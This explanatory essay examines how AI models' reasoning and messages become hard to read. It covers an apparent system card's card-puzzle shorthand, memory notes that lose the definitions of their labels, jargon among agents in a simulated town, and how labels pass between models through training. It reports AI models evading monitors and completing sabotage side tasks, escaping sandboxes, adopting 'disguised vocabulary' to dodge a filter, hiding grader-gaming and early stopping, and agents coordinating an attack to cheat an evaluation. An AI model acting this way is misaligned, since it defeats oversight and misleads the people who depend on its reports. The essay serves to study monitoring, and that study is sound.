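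The researchers trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using reinforcement learning for some versions and worked solutions for others. Three other models then read part of each chain of thought, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. For the Llama and Gemma models, reinforcement learning made the answer harder to guess than training on worked solutions, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new, but three small models are not much evidence for it.

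This method does not identify which words have changed meaning. An answer can be harder to guess because "rounding error" has a new meaning, or because the model skipped a step or reasoned badly. A direct test would have to follow particular words through training, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for "watchers".

Sullivan and Koller also had models read reasoning written by other models with the same base model and training problems but different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with reinforcement learning understood one another's reasoning less well than those trained on worked solutions. Training a monitor on the same tasks as the model it monitors would therefore not guarantee that it learned the same vocabulary.

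## Claude Mythos 5: a card puzzle worked in invented shorthand

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes an example of reasoning that outsiders struggle to follow. The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 was released generally with extra safeguards, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. In one training transcript, the model works through a card puzzle using card symbols, arrows, skull emojis and phrases such as "rotator-slot-SINGLE". Most of its reasoning is much easier to read. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning overall as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, usually because of jargon or clipped phrasing, and only rarely almost completely illegible.

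### How Anthropic found the transcript

During reinforcement learning, Mythos 5 attempted tasks in many "environments", each with one kind of task and a way to score it. This produced far more text than researchers could read, so they sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training. They used two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, to summarise the transcripts recursively, which generally means summarising a long transcript in parts and then summarising the summaries. This automated system also assessed every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

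Their most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible during long attempts in a few environments. The model would start using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, then typically return to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. Illegible reasoning was most common and most severe in the card puzzle. Near the end of training, Mythos 5 still began these puzzles in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible.

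This pattern makes the shorthand easy to miss. Someone who reads only the model's replies will see ordinary prose, and so may a monitor that samples only the beginning and end of a long chain of thought. The return to normal language also suggests that the model can still write plainly. Anthropic's account of the review does not identify a cause, but each line of shorthand may make the next more likely, because the model generates new text based on what it has already written.

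The review found little sign of deceptive behaviour and no clear evidence of unexpected goals. This is reassuring only to the extent that the summarising models interpreted the illegible passages correctly, because the software assessed the summaries and any error in them could affect its assessment. Even an accurate summary would tend to replace a strange label with ordinary words, so its readers might not learn that the label existed. Anthropic's account does not give the share of transcripts that contained illegible reasoning.

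A separate audit compared Mythos 5 with earlier Claude models. Investigator models ran about 2,900 sessions with each model in simulated scenarios, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen measures. Illegible reasoning was clearly more common or severe in Mythos 5 than in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. The audit also measured unfaithful reasoning, which it defined as reasoning that would mislead a reader about the final output, or output that would mislead a reader about the reasoning. On this measure, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much better than Sonnet 4.6.

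One transcript from the audit contains a milder oddity. While investigating whether someone had tampered with its experiment files, Mythos 5 wrote ".bak证明 original dead=7". The Chinese word means "prove", so the phrase means that a backup file proves the original list of dead features had seven entries. Like "因为" in DeepSeek's case, the foreign word is easy to look up.

Anthropic may have expected some loss of legibility. Before publication, it asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview listed legibility among the ways the new model had got worse. It wrote that staff had expected some of these declines as likely results of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but did not specify which.

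### Working out the rules of the puzzle

Anthropic calls the task only "a card puzzle", and the published passage starts in the middle of an argument and includes no rules, so the interpretation below is an inference from the transcript.

The moves closely match those of FreeCell, a solitaire game in which the player deals the whole pack face up into eight columns and tries to sort it by suit. Within the columns, the player can place a card on one that is one rank higher and of the opposite colour, such as a red 9 on a black 10. A few spaces called cells can each hold one card while the player rearranges the others.

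In the transcript, "t1", "t2", "t6" and "t8" appear to be columns. Every move of one card onto another follows FreeCell's rule that a card goes on one of the opposite color and the next higher rank, including 4♥ onto 5♣, 7♣ onto 8♥, 9♥ onto 10♠ and J♥ onto Q♠. This version seems to have three cells instead of the standard four, because the model writes "FULL" after listing three cards and treats a fourth as fatal.

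A reader who knows these rules can work out many of the labels. "Celled" means placed in a cell, "dig" means remove cards from a column to reach those underneath, and "drains" means moves from a cell to a column. The table covers the less obvious terms.

| Label | Probable meaning | How well the text supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Window | The period during which a card occupies a cell | Well: the model gives a start and an end for 9♥ and checks for overlaps |
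| Seat | A place where a card can legally go | Well: "7♣'s-seat-8♥" follows the rule for columns, and a king's seat is a cleared column |
| Chunk | A run of cards that the model wants to move together | Partly: the passage never lists the cards |
| Rotator | The last free cell, which different cards use in turn | Fairly well: it follows a list of two cards already in cells and "+1" |
| The triangle | 9♥, 4♣ and 8♥, which all need cells when only two are available | Partly: the cards are clear, but the name may also refer to a circular dependency |
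| Crack | Some later event that lets 2♣ leave its cell | Poorly: the word appears once, without an explanation |

### Decoding the argument

The passage opens with "OVERLAP-ANALYSIS". In plain English, its first argument is roughly this:

Once column 1 is dug out, the 9♥ has to wait in a cell until 10♠ is free. To free 10♠, the player must remove K♣, 2♣ and 7♣ from column 8, and 2♣ will need a cell too. Since 6♠ and J♦ are already in cells, four cards need cells and there are only three.

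A reader can check this argument without knowing anything else about the layout. "Window" is a sensible label, since people use it in much the same way when they schedule meetings or deliveries. The skulls after "FOUR" mark the plan as a failure, and they appear at other dead ends too.

The model next considers moving the chunk onto K♣. In FreeCell, a player moves a run of cards by temporarily putting all but one of them in free spaces. The longest run that can move is therefore

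(free cells + 1) × 2ᵉ,

where e is the number of empty columns. With all three cells full and no empty column, only one card can move at a time. This matches the model's "chunk-cap-=-1" and supports the guess that the game is FreeCell.

Working out which cards are in the chunk is harder. Only a red queen can go onto K♣, so the chunk presumably begins with one. The model also writes "cap-4". If this means that the chunk has four cards, it would run from a red queen down to a black 9. That would fit the model's plan to put 8♥ on 9♠ after the chunk moves. But 9♠ could also be under the chunk, and "cap-4" could refer to the number of cards the model had expected to be able to move.

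The model uses even its arrows inconsistently. It first writes a chain with "⟸" in which preparing column 8 requires moving K♣ to column 2, which requires digging out column 2, which requires moving 4♥ and 3♣ onto 5♣, which requires digging out column 1. Each arrow here means "requires", so later steps come first. A second chain covers some of the same moves in the opposite order, from putting 9♥ in a cell to moving the chunk. If the arrow still meant "requires", the chunk would have to move before 9♥ went into a cell. The model instead concludes that 9♥ has to go into a cell before the chunk moves, which makes sense only if the arrow now means "is needed for".

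English speakers also use "because" to give either a cause ("The shop opened because Ana unlocked it") or a purpose ("Ana unlocked it because the shop had to open"). A monitor that used a fixed glossary for Mythos 5's symbols would read the second chain backwards.

The model uses "the triangle" near the end, after trying to delay moving J♦ to a cell. It sets out a timeline, and the table gives a plain-English version.

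| Step | Cards in cells | Free cells |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the timeline | 6♠ | 2 |
| After digging column 1 | 6♠, 9♥ | 1 |
| After digging column 2 | 6♠, 9♥, 4♣ | 0 |
| While digging column 6 | 8♥ also needs a cell | None available |

The model writes "THE-TRIANGLE", lists 9♥, 4♣ and 8♥, and adds the German word "verdammt" ("damn"). It then tries digging through column 6 before column 2. This lets it move 8♥ to a cell but leaves no room for J♦, and the excerpt ends with a long "AAAARGH". Anthropic reports that outbursts of frustration were more abrupt and overt in Mythos 5's training than in Opus 4.8's.

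There may also be a mistake in the timeline. While digging column 6, the model plans to move 9♦ and 8♠ together onto 10♣ and writes that this needs no cell. With every cell full, moving two cards together requires an empty column. Column 2 may be empty by then, since the model has just dug through it, but the excerpt does not make this clear. A reader can understand nearly every word of the excerpt and still need the original layout to check whether the step is valid.

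Most of the passage is compressed shorthand, although the hyphens between words and the repeated skulls don't appear to make it any shorter. "Rotator" and "the triangle" are better examples of coined labels. Earlier parts of the transcript may define them, along with "crack", and explain why 6♠ is in a cell. The model refers to points "(ii)" and "(iv)" of a list that must have come earlier, and it calls J♦ "the new cancer", which implies that another card had already caused similar trouble.

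The excerpt alone doesn't show whether the model made up these labels while working on the puzzle or learned them in training. A researcher could find out by comparing transcripts from the same environment, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3's "watchers".

FreeCell also makes this kind of shorthand unusually easy to decode. The rules are fixed, every object has a standard symbol, and an incorrect translation soon leads to an illegal move. A reader has no such check for o3's "vantage" or "illusions". If Mythos 5 wrote about a company's computer network in this style, "seat" and "chunk" could refer to many things, and a monitor would need the network's files to work out what each word meant.

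### Why dense reasoning did not help it hide

Anthropic had a particular reason to test how well monitors could oversee Mythos 5, because technical errors had exposed some of its reasoning to training pressure. In one of the tests, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a long, legitimate task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. The prompt includes a warning that the monitor will see the model's reasoning and an instruction not to mention the side task.

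In nearly every run, Mythos 5 attempted the side task and mentioned it in its reasoning, so a monitor that could read the reasoning almost always caught it. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, Mythos 5 completed the side task undetected 14.4 percent of the time, close to Mythos Preview's 15.5 percent. Mythos Preview was generally better at hiding its intentions from a monitor that could read its reasoning.

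Dense writing can leave out grammar and still include the incriminating facts. Suppose the model that fixes invoices writes, "totals ✓ ⟹ cp cust-list → outside srv, no log 💀". The line is unpleasant to read, but a monitor can easily see that the model plans to copy the customer list to an outside server without leaving a record. To conceal the plan, the model would have to omit it or describe it in terms the monitor did not understand. Writing "Totals are correct. Next, I will finish the report" would conceal it much better, and a judge would score that text higher for legibility.

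Anthropic's attempts to make Mythos 5 stealthier support this. The most effective method it reported for this test was an addition to the prompt, found by automated search, that raised undetected success from near zero to 9.2 percent. The addition required the model to follow a rigid template in its reasoning, which made the reasoning more orderly and left no room to discuss the side task. Fine-tuning on examples of successful sabotage had a weaker effect and made the model refuse the side task more often.

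These results do not show that a monitor could spot a harmful plan written like the card transcript. The most illegible reasoning came from a few training environments, and the SHADE-Arena tasks may not have produced much of it. A more direct test would be to rewrite SHADE-Arena transcripts in the style of the card puzzle, keeping the same plans and actions, and measure how many the monitor still catches. A monitor might also flag a passage just because it is illegible, though this would help little if harmless puzzles caused many false alarms.

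Other evidence from the same assessment suggests that what the model leaves unwritten is a greater problem than its shorthand. o3 often wrote about "watchers" and graders. Anthropic found from Mythos 5's internal activity that it also sometimes considered whether it was being graded, or how to satisfy a grader in ways the user would not want, but it almost never wrote this down. The same methods found cases in which Mythos 5 stopped work early and internally attributed this to fatigue or a limited token budget, but mentioned neither reason in its text.

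Anthropic did find a single incident, though, in which the model tried to disguise its wording. Several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems had accidentally received the same directory and began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords, and decided to avoid it by using what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Nothing in the card puzzle transcript suggests that the model was trying to avoid a monitor.

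### Conflicting results on monitoring

Anthropic also repeated the test that OpenAI published in March, in which models follow instructions about their own reasoning. On advice from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it used a prompt designed to bring out more of this ability. Mythos 5 controlled its reasoning better than Opus 4.8 and about as well as Mythos Preview. At high reasoning effort, its score rose more with the new prompt than that of any other model Anthropic tested. With the original prompt, Anthropic would have considerably underestimated how well Mythos 5 could control its reasoning.

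AISI's own version of the test, run with all models at maximum effort, gave somewhat different results. Mythos 5 followed the instructions 64 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Mythos Preview and 30 percent for Opus 4.8. The test measures what a model can do when asked, so it does not show how often Mythos 5 leaves things out without being asked.

Another set of tests came from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The questions come from mathematics contests and graduate-level physics, and each has only a few known solutions. The researchers assume that a model that answers correctly used one of them, so a judge checks whether one appears in the model's reasoning. If a problem can be solved only with conservation of momentum, for example, the judge looks for that principle. Mythos 5 did about as well as recent Claude models.

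This is good evidence that it was not routinely skipping or obscuring the central steps on such questions. But a judge can recognise a standard theorem in very terse notation much more easily than a labelled card arrangement that exists only in one puzzle. Anthropic did not run the part of the test set that changes something in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning reveals the change's influence, because the changes had affected recent Claude models too little to give useful results.

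The results of AISI's sabotage tests were more worrying. Its researchers had full access to the reasoning of a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and used ControlArena, a test that also combines an ordinary task with a harmful one. Mythos 5 completed harmful tasks undetected more often than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. It could often do both tasks without writing any reasoning, though its attacks then tended to be less subtle.

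Against a weak monitor that looked only at actions, more than 60 percent of its attacks succeeded, while the monitor scored below 60 percent on a measure called AUROC:

AUROC = P(score of a random harmful run > score of a random harmless run),

with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses scores 50 percent, so this one was little better than chance. A more capable monitor did substantially better but still missed some attacks.

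AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, whether a monitor read its reasoning or its actions. Anthropic agreed that it was harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier to monitor. Anthropic had again found Mythos 5 less stealthy than Mythos Preview in a second sabotage test, with high-stakes software tasks. Anthropic attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the tasks and monitors.

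That explanation is plausible. In SHADE-Arena, a monitor does better when it reads the reasoning, because Mythos 5 usually mentions its plan there, while AISI's weak monitor is given no reasoning. AISI acknowledges that it used simple tasks, made limited efforts to improve the models' and monitors' performance, and did not reproduce Anthropic's monitoring. Neither organisation's results suggest that jargon was the main reason monitors failed.

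### Later Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It is uncertain whether their reasoning became easier to read. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Pilot users had complained about Mythos 5's dense writing, so this may be a real improvement. But clearer communication with users does not imply clearer reasoning, since Mythos 5 usually returned to ordinary language before it replied. The most direct comparison would be to give the newer models the same card puzzles and apply the June audit's measure of illegible reasoning.

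Researchers can also learn about these models without relying on their wording. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator model used tools for reading a model's internal state. A judge then decided whether the model was internally treating its situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

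This method could detect a belief that a model expressed in private jargon or did not write down at all, but only if the investigator interprets the internal state correctly. cheema also objects that Anthropic's system card describes the results confusingly and barely indicates how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour.

On 2 December, the British institute AISI published a broader assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute had warned of this in May. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include evidence from actions and outputs, so a model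 can become harder to monitor even if its written reasoning stays legible.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes some of the institute's results. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

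In a third experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent of theirs, and an unidentified newer model that the institute calls DERWENT did so in 32 percent.

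The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the monitor never saw the reasoning, these results do not show whether Mythos 5.2 would have written about its plans clearly, in shorthand or not at all.

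## Labels that outlast the task: memory files, messages and groups of agents

Mythos 5's "rotator" and "triangle" probably had no use once the card game was over. A label can last much longer when a model saves it in notes or sends it to other agents. Many agents keep memory files, which they write in one session and read in a later one. The later session starts without the earlier reasoning, so anything the notes leave out is unavailable to both the model and the people watching it.

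### When a note drops the definition

Suppose an agent looks after the web shop's invoices and starts a new session each week.

In the first session, the model finds the orders whose totals are one cent too high because the code rounds too early. It calls these errors "ghost cents" in its reasoning and fixes the code. Before finishing, it saves a note: "Ghost cents fixed in orders. Check refunds for ghosts."

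The agent begins the second session by reading the note. It finds 40 refunds that are off by a cent or two because of currency conversion, and assumes these are the "ghosts". They turn out to be harmless, so it writes: "Clear ghosts on sight. Report ghost clusters only." By "ghost cluster" it means ten or more ghosts from one customer, but it doesn't save that definition either.

In the third session, the agent finds 300 payments that are each two cents short. An employee has been diverting the money. The agent mistakes the missing cents for ghosts, sees no cluster because every payment came from a different customer, and reports, "300 ghosts cleared, no clusters."

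The agent never tried to deceive anyone, and each of its guesses was fairly reasonable. A monitor that reads only the third session will probably miss the mistake. To catch it, the monitor also needs the reasoning from the first session, where "ghost cent" had a narrow meaning that excluded these payments.

"Ghost cent" started as an in-context label. By the third session its definition is missing from the text, as it would be for a trained-in label. But the model didn't learn this label in training, so it has to guess the meaning from the note, as a human reader would. A developer who kept the first transcript can look up the definition there.

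A label is more likely than its definition to survive when notes are repeatedly summarised, because it is shorter and whoever writes the summary has just been using it. If each rewrite keeps the definition 90 percent of the time, the definition has about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of surviving seven rewrites. A label can also lose its definition within one long task, when software replaces older text with a summary to save space or when an agent delegates part of the work in a short message.

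### Anthropic's advice to developers

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, warns that the model's messages can be hard to follow after it has made many tool calls. They may contain chains of arrows or refer to thinking the user never saw. Developers receive only a summary of Fable 5's thinking, so the model could define a label in its thinking and then use it in a message to someone who cannot see the definition.

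Anthropic suggests an instruction developers can add to their prompts that lets the model use terse shorthand between tool calls but tells it to write the final summary in complete sentences, without "labels you made up earlier". The instruction explains that "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs", and tells the model to drop such terms or reintroduce them. Anthropic presumably wrote this because made-up labels were reaching users, though its guide includes no estimate of how often.

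The instruction covers what the model writes for users and does not mention its notes to itself. The guide separately recommends storing each lesson in its own memory file, with a one-line summary and an explanation of why the lesson mattered. That explanation could help the model work out what a label means in a later session. But the guide also advises against saving anything the chat history already records. Taken literally, this would keep the definition of "ghost cent" out of memory, and a later session might not load the chat history.

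Developers could instead require each note to define any coined term it uses. They could also test the notes by having a separate agent with a fresh context read only the memory file and explain every label in it, then comparing its answers with the original transcript. Anthropic recommends using such agents to check long-running work. This test would probably have caught the missing definition of "ghost cent" after the first session.

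Users have nicknamed the Claude models' writing style "Claudish". They complain about stock phrases and about compressed half-sentences full of technical nouns, which some find more common after Claude has worked on its own for a while. They also complain that, when asked for a corrected report, Claude may mark findings as "retracted" or add a section on what has changed. The new version then makes sense only to someone who has read the old one, which is much like the memory problem.

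These anecdotes are weak evidence about coined labels. Claude also writes like this in its first reply to a prompt, before it has built up a vocabulary, and some of the words that annoy people are ordinary programmers' slang, such as "wedge" for making a program get stuck. Phrases Claude often uses also turn up in LinkedIn posts and colleagues' documents, but people may be pasting in text that Claude wrote. If people used the phrases in conversation, that would be stronger evidence that they had adopted them.

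### Sixteen days in Emergence World

Agents that work in groups read one another's messages as well as their own notes, so a label one agent uses can spread to the whole group. The best-known example is Emergence World, a simulated town built by the New York company Emergence AI. The paper *EMERGENCE WORLD* explains that the platform runs agents for weeks because some effects take that long to build up.

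In the first season, 50 agents lived in five separate copies of the town for 15 days. *Five Identical Worlds, One Swapped Model* (2026) describes each agent as a language model that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, sees the result and remembers it. Each agent's memory consisted of a log of events, a diary that it reread and a record of its relationships. An agent that wrote a phrase in its diary would therefore see it again later.

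The second season produced the findings about language, which the Guardian reported on 15 September 2026. As Fernández de Lis (2026) describes in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, Emergence put ten agents in each of eight worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth used a mixture. All the agents had the same rules, more than 120 tools, real news and New York's current weather, but no instructions to invent words.

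SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) adds that this season had a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system. The models ran more than 850,000 times and processed almost 50 billion tokens, or a little under 60,000 tokens per run. Most of those tokens were presumably text that the agents read, so each new message followed a lot of earlier material that the model could imitate.

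The table lists four of the phrases that spread.

| Phrase | World | Reported meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger remembers who | Mistral | Past behaviour will affect how others judge you | Nearly 5,000 |
| Cold read | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| Name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| Clean null | GPT | A confirmed absence of any signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

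The first phrase came from one agent, and others adopted it. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) quotes it as "the ledger remembers" and reports more than 5,000 uses, perhaps because the shorter wording matches more sentences. Either figure is about 31 uses per agent per day.

The reported meaning seems to be based on how the agents used the phrase, which was mostly as a warning. It also fits a world in which agents could gain or lose reputation, and an English speaker could guess most of it without context. Researchers could test it more directly by replacing the phrase with "people will remember what you did" and checking whether the other agents responded the same way.

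Reviewers also estimated how many messages they could not understand. The share rose within days to nearly 55 percent in the Gemini world, about 50 percent in the GPT world and more than 40 percent in the Claude world. It reached 20 percent for DeepSeek but stayed below 5 percent for Qwen and Mistral for almost the whole time. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

The most repeated phrase in the table therefore came from one of the easiest worlds to read. A group can repeat a motto thousands of times without becoming hard to understand, so counting coined phrases is a poor substitute for checking whether a reader can follow the messages.

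Tony Thorne, who directs the slang and new language archive at King's College London, read the transcripts for the Guardian. He found them "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien", mixing poetic and technical language with standard metaphors. One Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This apparently meant that the document had become more accurate after three separate reviews by independent reviewers, or "cold hands".

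Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, distinguished between observability and understandability. Emergence could record everything its agents wrote to one another, but its reviewers could not follow about half of the messages in the GPT world. An organisation that promises to log its agents' messages is therefore promising only observability.

Thorne later asked ChatGPT to put five of the agents' sentences into plain English and published the results in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION* (Thorne, 2026). They show how a translation can sound convincing and still be wrong. One DeepSeek agent had written that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". ChatGPT gave "demurrage" a normal meaning, a charge for delay, but in the simulation it meant a tax on idle wealth, according to Tech Times UK. The agent was probably writing about keeping money in circulation, but ChatGPT's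 version is about stopping people from avoiding an issue.

ChatGPT was more cautious about "Your spine is the hemorrhage. Article 5 IS the scalpel." It guessed that Article 5 was a legal provision but could not identify which one. The agents operated under a constitution, so someone with that document could probably find the article, but they would still have to work out what the "spine" was. ChatGPT concluded that some of these sentences may not contain enough information to have a definite meaning, in which case a glossary would not help.

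### Testing the "secret language" headlines

Some of the agents' messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent about 20 years studying how groups develop conventions, writes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody has shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. News coverage typically suggested otherwise, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), and the headline of Fernández de Lis's article gave the agents a motive, "to shut humans out".

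Several of the coined phrases are close to existing English. Actors call performing an unfamiliar script a "cold read", and scientists call a finding of no effect a "null result". DeepSeek's agents used "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others, and its meaning is easy to guess. The grammar is mostly English too, so "jargon" describes this better than "language".

Agents that wanted to exclude people might write plainly when they thought nobody was watching and switch to jargon when they thought a person was reading. Changing style for different audiences was one of the signs ChatGPT listed when Thorne asked it how to recognise a real speech community among agents. Emergence reported episodes of deliberate deception, but an agent can lie in plain English, so those episodes do not show that the jargon was meant to exclude people.

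In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two negotiating agents without rewarding them for using normal English, and the agents' messages turned into repetitive strings. The researchers changed the training to keep the output readable. According to SmarterArticles, news reports turned this into a story about a company shutting down an AI in fear after it invented a secret language.

Facebook's training changed its agents' weights, whereas Emergence used other companies' finished models, whose weights presumably stayed the same for the 16 days. The new phrases in Emergence's simulation must therefore have persisted through messages and memory. This makes them in-context labels, and someone with the complete logs should be able to find where each one began. Outsiders can't do this yet, because Emergence has published the agents' profiles, constitution and tool catalogue but has only announced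 the full transcripts, not released them. Meanwhile, researchers could search the published files for words such as "ledger", which the agents may have picked up from the simulation's documents.

Simple imitation could explain much of what happened, since a model is more likely to repeat a phrase that appears often in the text it has just read. In Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve*, Deepak Akkil of Emergence describes a similar pattern in agents' actions. He says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way.

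Phrases can also outlast the agents that introduced them. Cognizant (2026), a technology services company, describes a simulated world called TerraLingua in which one agent with no personality instructions began writing poetry. Its descendants continued for about 28 generations, wrote nearly 6,000 poems and adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS".

Agents can copy a phrase without agreeing on what it means. "The ledger remembers" could have spread as a slogan that agents added to messages because their neighbours did. "Cold read" is a better candidate for a real convention. The agents used it to settle disputes, which would have been difficult if they disagreed about what counted as one. It also spread in the mixed world, so it was not just the habit of a single model.

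Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. Emergence ran each world only once, so nobody knows whether another group of Claude agents would also arrive at "name-first". Clearing the agents' memories every night would show how much the phrases depend on stored text. Running one agent alone for 16 days would show how much of the strange style develops without a group. Researchers could also plant a meaningless motto, such as "the kettle remembers", in one agent's messages. If it spread as quickly as "the ledger remembers", that phrase's popularity would be weak evidence that it is useful.

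The estimates of unreadable messages also need a comparison. Outsiders who opened a hospital's or a trading firm's internal messages after two weeks would find many of them baffling too, like the late listeners in the tangram experiments. If reviewers who had read a world's messages from the first day still could not follow half of them, that would be much stronger evidence of a problem than the same result from reviewers who saw a random sample.

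### How a group settles on a word

Controlled studies make it less surprising that the agents converged on shared phrases. Baronchelli and colleagues have long used the Naming Game, in which simple simulated agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something. No agent leads the group or can see what the whole group is doing.

A version with only two competing names shows why one of them tends to win. Suppose some agents call an independent check a "cold read" and others call it a "blind check". At each meeting, a random speaker uses one of the names it knows. If the listener knows that name too, both agents forget the other one. If not, the listener learns it. Let a be the share of agents who know only "cold read", b the share who know only "blind check", and m the share who know both. In a large group, the average change in the lead of "cold read" is

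d(a − b)/dt = m(a − b),

where one unit of time gives each agent an average of one turn as speaker. If 40 percent know only "cold read", 30 percent know only "blind check" and 30 percent know both, the lead is 10 percentage points and is growing by 3 points per unit of time. The more popular name gains ground just because it is ahead. If the names start level, chance decides which one gets the first small lead.

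A group can adopt one name over another even if neither is better. In a group of ten agents, a few early messages could easily determine which name is adopted. This is another reason not to treat the phrases from a single run as characteristic of a model.

In 2015, Damon Centola and Baronchelli tested a similar game with people, who earned a reward when they and their partner chose the same name for a face. A single name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but different names could survive in different parts of the network when people could meet only certain others. Companies that run many separate teams of agents might likewise end up with several local vocabularies, and a monitor that has learned one might misread another.

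Baronchelli and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with language models in 2025. The models also settled on shared conventions without a leader, but the groups sometimes developed a bias towards one option even when the individual models had none. The team later found that changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create a new one or reverse the models' individual preference. A developer who tests one agent at a time could therefore miss vocabulary that develops only in a group, or only in a large one.

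*The Interface Is the Harness* (2026) discusses two other studies of artificial languages. *Searching for Structure* found that pairs of language models playing controlled games can develop shared vocabularies with an internal structure. *Shaping Shared Languages* found that the languages models develop with each other differ systematically from those people develop with each other. When a model played with a person, the resulting language was more like human language. Including people in a group's conversations might therefore help keep its vocabulary readable, but a person would be unable to keep up with agents that exchange thousands of messages a day.

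These experiments set out to produce conventions, and some rewarded agreement. Emergence did neither, so its results suggest that shared phrases can also arise while agents are working on other things. According to Baronchelli, some of the phrases even became patterns for new ones, much as "ghost" led to "ghost cluster" in the invoice example.

### Shared words with practical force

A more serious case comes from the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. During evaluations, agents had discovered a message board they could all use. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, found that the agents had developed conventions for identifying themselves, sharing files and dividing up resources. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP" came to affect what agents did. After some agents impersonated others, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

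A person can understand "VETO" immediately, so this vocabulary was much easier to read than "mouthless action-change", another phrase from Emergence World. It was also more consequential, because the agents used it to organise an attack they hoped would let them cheat on an evaluation. Baronchelli thinks the conventions did not cause the attack but helped the agents coordinate once it was under way. To judge how dangerous a shared label is, an investigator has to know both what it means and what the agents do when they read it.

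In this case, investigators could still follow the agents' thinking. They found that some agents had recognised the attack as wrong and outside their task, but joined in because helping the group seemed useful. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* that METR examined about 1,300 unedited chains of thought. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, fears that a future investigator will open such records and find "numbers everywhere".

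## Training on model outputs: how a label passes from one model to the next

The agents in Emergence World kept their phrases in messages and diaries, so deleting them would presumably have deleted the phrases too. A coined label is harder to remove once a developer has trained a new model on text that contains it, because the label has affected the model's weights. The model may then use the label in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it.

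### How one model's text reaches another

A label passes most directly from one model to the next when the newer model is fine-tuned on the older one's reasoning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it initialised the model's behaviour with supervised learning on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5. The newer model learns the older one's wording, so if the transcripts contain the label "ghost cents", it learns to use that label too.

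A label can become harder to understand as it passes from one model to the next. Suppose a model defines "ghost cent" whenever it first uses the term in a problem, and its successor trains on thousands of these transcripts. The successor sees the definition so often that it can use the label without restating it. If developers then reward short reasoning, the successor may drop the definition and keep the label. The in-context label would then have become a trained-in one. The developer could still find the definition in the fine-tuning data, but someone who reads only the newer model's transcripts could not.

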